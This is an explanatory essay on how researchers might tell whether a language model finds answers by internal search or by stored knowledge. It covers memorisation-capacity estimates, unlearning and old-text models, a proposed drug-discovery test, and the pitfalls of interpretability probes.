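The materials experiment was partly a test of this kind. The test formulas first appeared in a public database after November 2024, while the two models' original training data ended in June and August of that year. In 72.3% of cases, the combination of elements was also missing from the researchers' own training examples. The models therefore can't have recalled most of the answers, although a new material may differ from a known one by a single element. The models could also reason in writing, so their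 success doesn't show what one forward pass can do.

The choice of training examples also mattered. With the same number of examples, the success rate rose from 21.3% to 27.8% when every combination of elements appeared only once instead of repeatedly. More reasoning raised the success rate but did not remove this advantage, so what the models had learned affected which new answers they found even when they could search in text.

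Another approach is to disguise a known problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a language model with 20 billion weights to identify which of two rival scientific explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the text used the real names, but only 48% of the time when it used substitutes, and guessing would give 50%. The exception was relativity, which the model identified 100% of the time in both conditions because its formula is recognisable even with different symbols. A disguise has to hide such clues without changing the problem.

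Accuracy on unfamiliar problems isn't enough to tell whether a model searched or relied on stored knowledge. A model can solve new equations without search by applying a learned procedure such as Gauss-Jordan elimination, and a model that does search may still fail because it compares many candidates but scores them all badly.

### Whether the weights could hold the answers

A model can't have stored more information than its weights can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers on random sequences of tokens. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers added data, the amount each model memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

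DeepMind's largest chess network from 2024 has 270 million weights, so at about 3.6 bits per weight it could hold about 0.97 billion bits. Its training data covered about 530 million boards. Picking one of 30 legal moves takes about 4.9 bits, so a list of the best move for each board would need about 2.6 billion bits. The network could store little more than a third of that list, even if it stored nothing else.

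The figure of 3.6 bits per weight depends on the setting. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 from earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 in another family of transformers. The table shows what each value would mean for the chess network.

| Bits per weight | Total capacity (billion bits) | Bits available per board |
|---|---|---|
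| 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| 3.6 | 0.97 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 2.0 |

None of these comes close to 4.9 bits per board, but chess moves are not random. When a player can capture a piece that has just taken one of theirs, doing so is often the best move, and this one rule covers millions of boards. If simple rules narrowed the 30 moves to three equally likely ones, storing the final choice would take only 1.6 bits per board, or 0.84 billion bits in total, which would fit at 3.6 bits per weight. The calculation therefore rules out a plain list of moves, but not a set of rules with a long list of exceptions.

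The measured capacity is a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Even a network too small to store a list of answers is not necessarily searching. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages less once the data exceeded their capacity, and began to learn reusable patterns, which could be heuristics.

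### Removing a known discovery

Researchers could also remove a discovery from a model and test whether the model can derive it again. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposed removing a result along with its paraphrases, the smaller results behind it and any chain of facts that implies it. The model would then get only basic axioms and tools, and a proof checker such as Lean would check any new derivation. The paper contains no experiments.

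Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried a version of this with 20 well-known algorithms and three open models of 4 to 12 billion weights. They trained each model to stop disclosing what it knew about one algorithm, then gave it programming problems that required that algorithm. The model could reason in writing, run code and get feedback on failed attempts. Without hints, there were nine algorithms that no model ever recovered. With step-by-step hints, two of the models recovered all 20 at least once, so they could often carry out an idea they had not found on their own.

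Zhao and colleagues also tried preventing models from writing the algorithm's name, without changing the weights. This lowered the average success rate across four models by 23 percentage points. The models seem to have used the names as cues for recall.

The removal was imperfect, which makes both successes and failures hard to interpret. After the researchers removed Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest routes, the models' answers to 18% to 28% of test questions still contained some information about it, so their reinventions of it may have relied on retained knowledge. Removal can also damage other abilities. When the researchers removed a method for reversing a step in file compression, the largest model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 46%.

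Training a model only on old text avoids this damage. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with data up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. After seeing examples, related models could write a few correct programs in a computer language invented decades after their training text was written. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, a model turned a program that encoded a cipher into one that decoded it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

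These results fall far short of discovering relativity, but the models are also weak. Scanning errors in old books make training much less efficient, so a failure may be due to poor data. Later facts can also leak into the training data, and the 13-billion-weight model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 is not a reliable alternative, because the later knowledge remains in its weights.

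If a model rediscovered relativity, this would show that it had not stored the theory, but not how it found it. Zhao and colleagues' models could revise failed programs, so at least some of the models' successes involved search in text. To learn about internal search, researchers would have to ask for the answer without any written reasoning.

### One drug and one forward pass

Suppose a model, in one forward pass, names a compound for a disease that has no treatment, and trials show that the compound works. The researchers have the model's weights and training data. One success could be luck, so they need more cases, such as diseases whose first treatments appeared after the model's training data ended.

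| Test | Result that favours search | Result that favours stored knowledge | Result that favours a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation | Among equally familiar diseases, errors rise with the number of plausible compounds | Errors depend mainly on how often related facts appear in the training data | Both matter |
| New objective | The model immediately names a suitable alternative when an unfamiliar requirement excludes the first drug | It repeats the first drug | It switches, but only among a few familiar drugs |
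| Rejected candidates | Changing a rejected compound's score changes the answer | No rejected compound affects the answer | Only a few compounds compete, all closely associated with the disease |
| Unfamiliar problems | The model succeeds on invented diseases | It succeeds only on diseases that resemble treated ones | It does better than chance on invented diseases, but much worse than on familiar ones |
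| Storage | None | None | None |
| Removed knowledge | It finds the drug from basic biology alone | It fails without the few papers that link the drug to the disease | It needs those papers to propose the drug, then compares it with others |

The storage calculation can't rule out stored answers here because each answer is so small. Picking one compound out of a billion takes 30 bits, which nine weights could hold. One drug for each of 10,000 diseases would fit into fewer than 100,000 weights.

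To test the model on unfamiliar problems, researchers could invent a disease in an imaginary cell and describe the cell's rules in the prompt. A program could compute which of a hundred imaginary compounds restores the cell, without a trial. The model could not have read the answer, though it might still apply a general rule about how cells work.

The test of rejected candidates deserves the most weight because it is the only one that directly measures whether the model compares candidates. The others show only whether the model behaves like a system that searches, and a good enough set of rules could produce the same behavior.

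A model could combine stored knowledge with search. Learned associations might narrow a billion compounds to four, and later layers might compare those four. Narrowing a billion compounds to one takes about 30 halvings, of which the associations would account for about 28 and the search for two. Yet if the associations ranked the wrong compound first, the model would fail without the search. Estimating how much each part contributed would be more useful than deciding whether the model as a whole "searched".

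### The hardest confounds

A network could compare many compounds at once, with one layer scoring a thousand of them and the next keeping the best. Doubling the number of compounds would then not require more layers. The network would show no sequence of attempts, and its errors might hardly rise with the number of options. The scores could also overlap, each spread across many activations, so that a probe for one compound picks up traces of others. Researchers who expected something like a tree search could miss the comparison.

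The opposite mistake is to find a plan that the network doesn't use. A probe might read "compound B, too toxic" from the activations when the model had only recalled that fact and hadn't used it to produce the answer. Researchers usually test for this by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. But a large change can push the network into a state that never occurs normally, so a new answer may only mean that the change disrupted the network. If the answer stays the same, the network may still have used the information, because it may hold a second copy. Researchers can reduce these risks, but not remove them, by making small changes, comparing them with random changes, and editing several places at once.

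Even perfect measurements of a network would not settle some disagreements about whether it searches. Suppose a layer compares a list of numbers describing a disease with a stored list for each of a thousand compounds, and passes on the best match. One researcher could call this a search through a thousand candidates, and another could call it recall by association. Both would predict the same result for every possible change to the network, so no experiment could show that either was wrong. An experiment could, however, show whether the match scores depend only on stored similarity or also on what each compound would do in a patient.

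Some definitions of search also settle the question before any test is run. Wentworth's broad definition would count any general and reliable drug-finding model as searching, whatever its activations contained. Nwadike and colleagues require a process that can control when it stops, so a standard forward pass could hardly qualify, even if researchers found a thousand rejected compounds represented in its activations.
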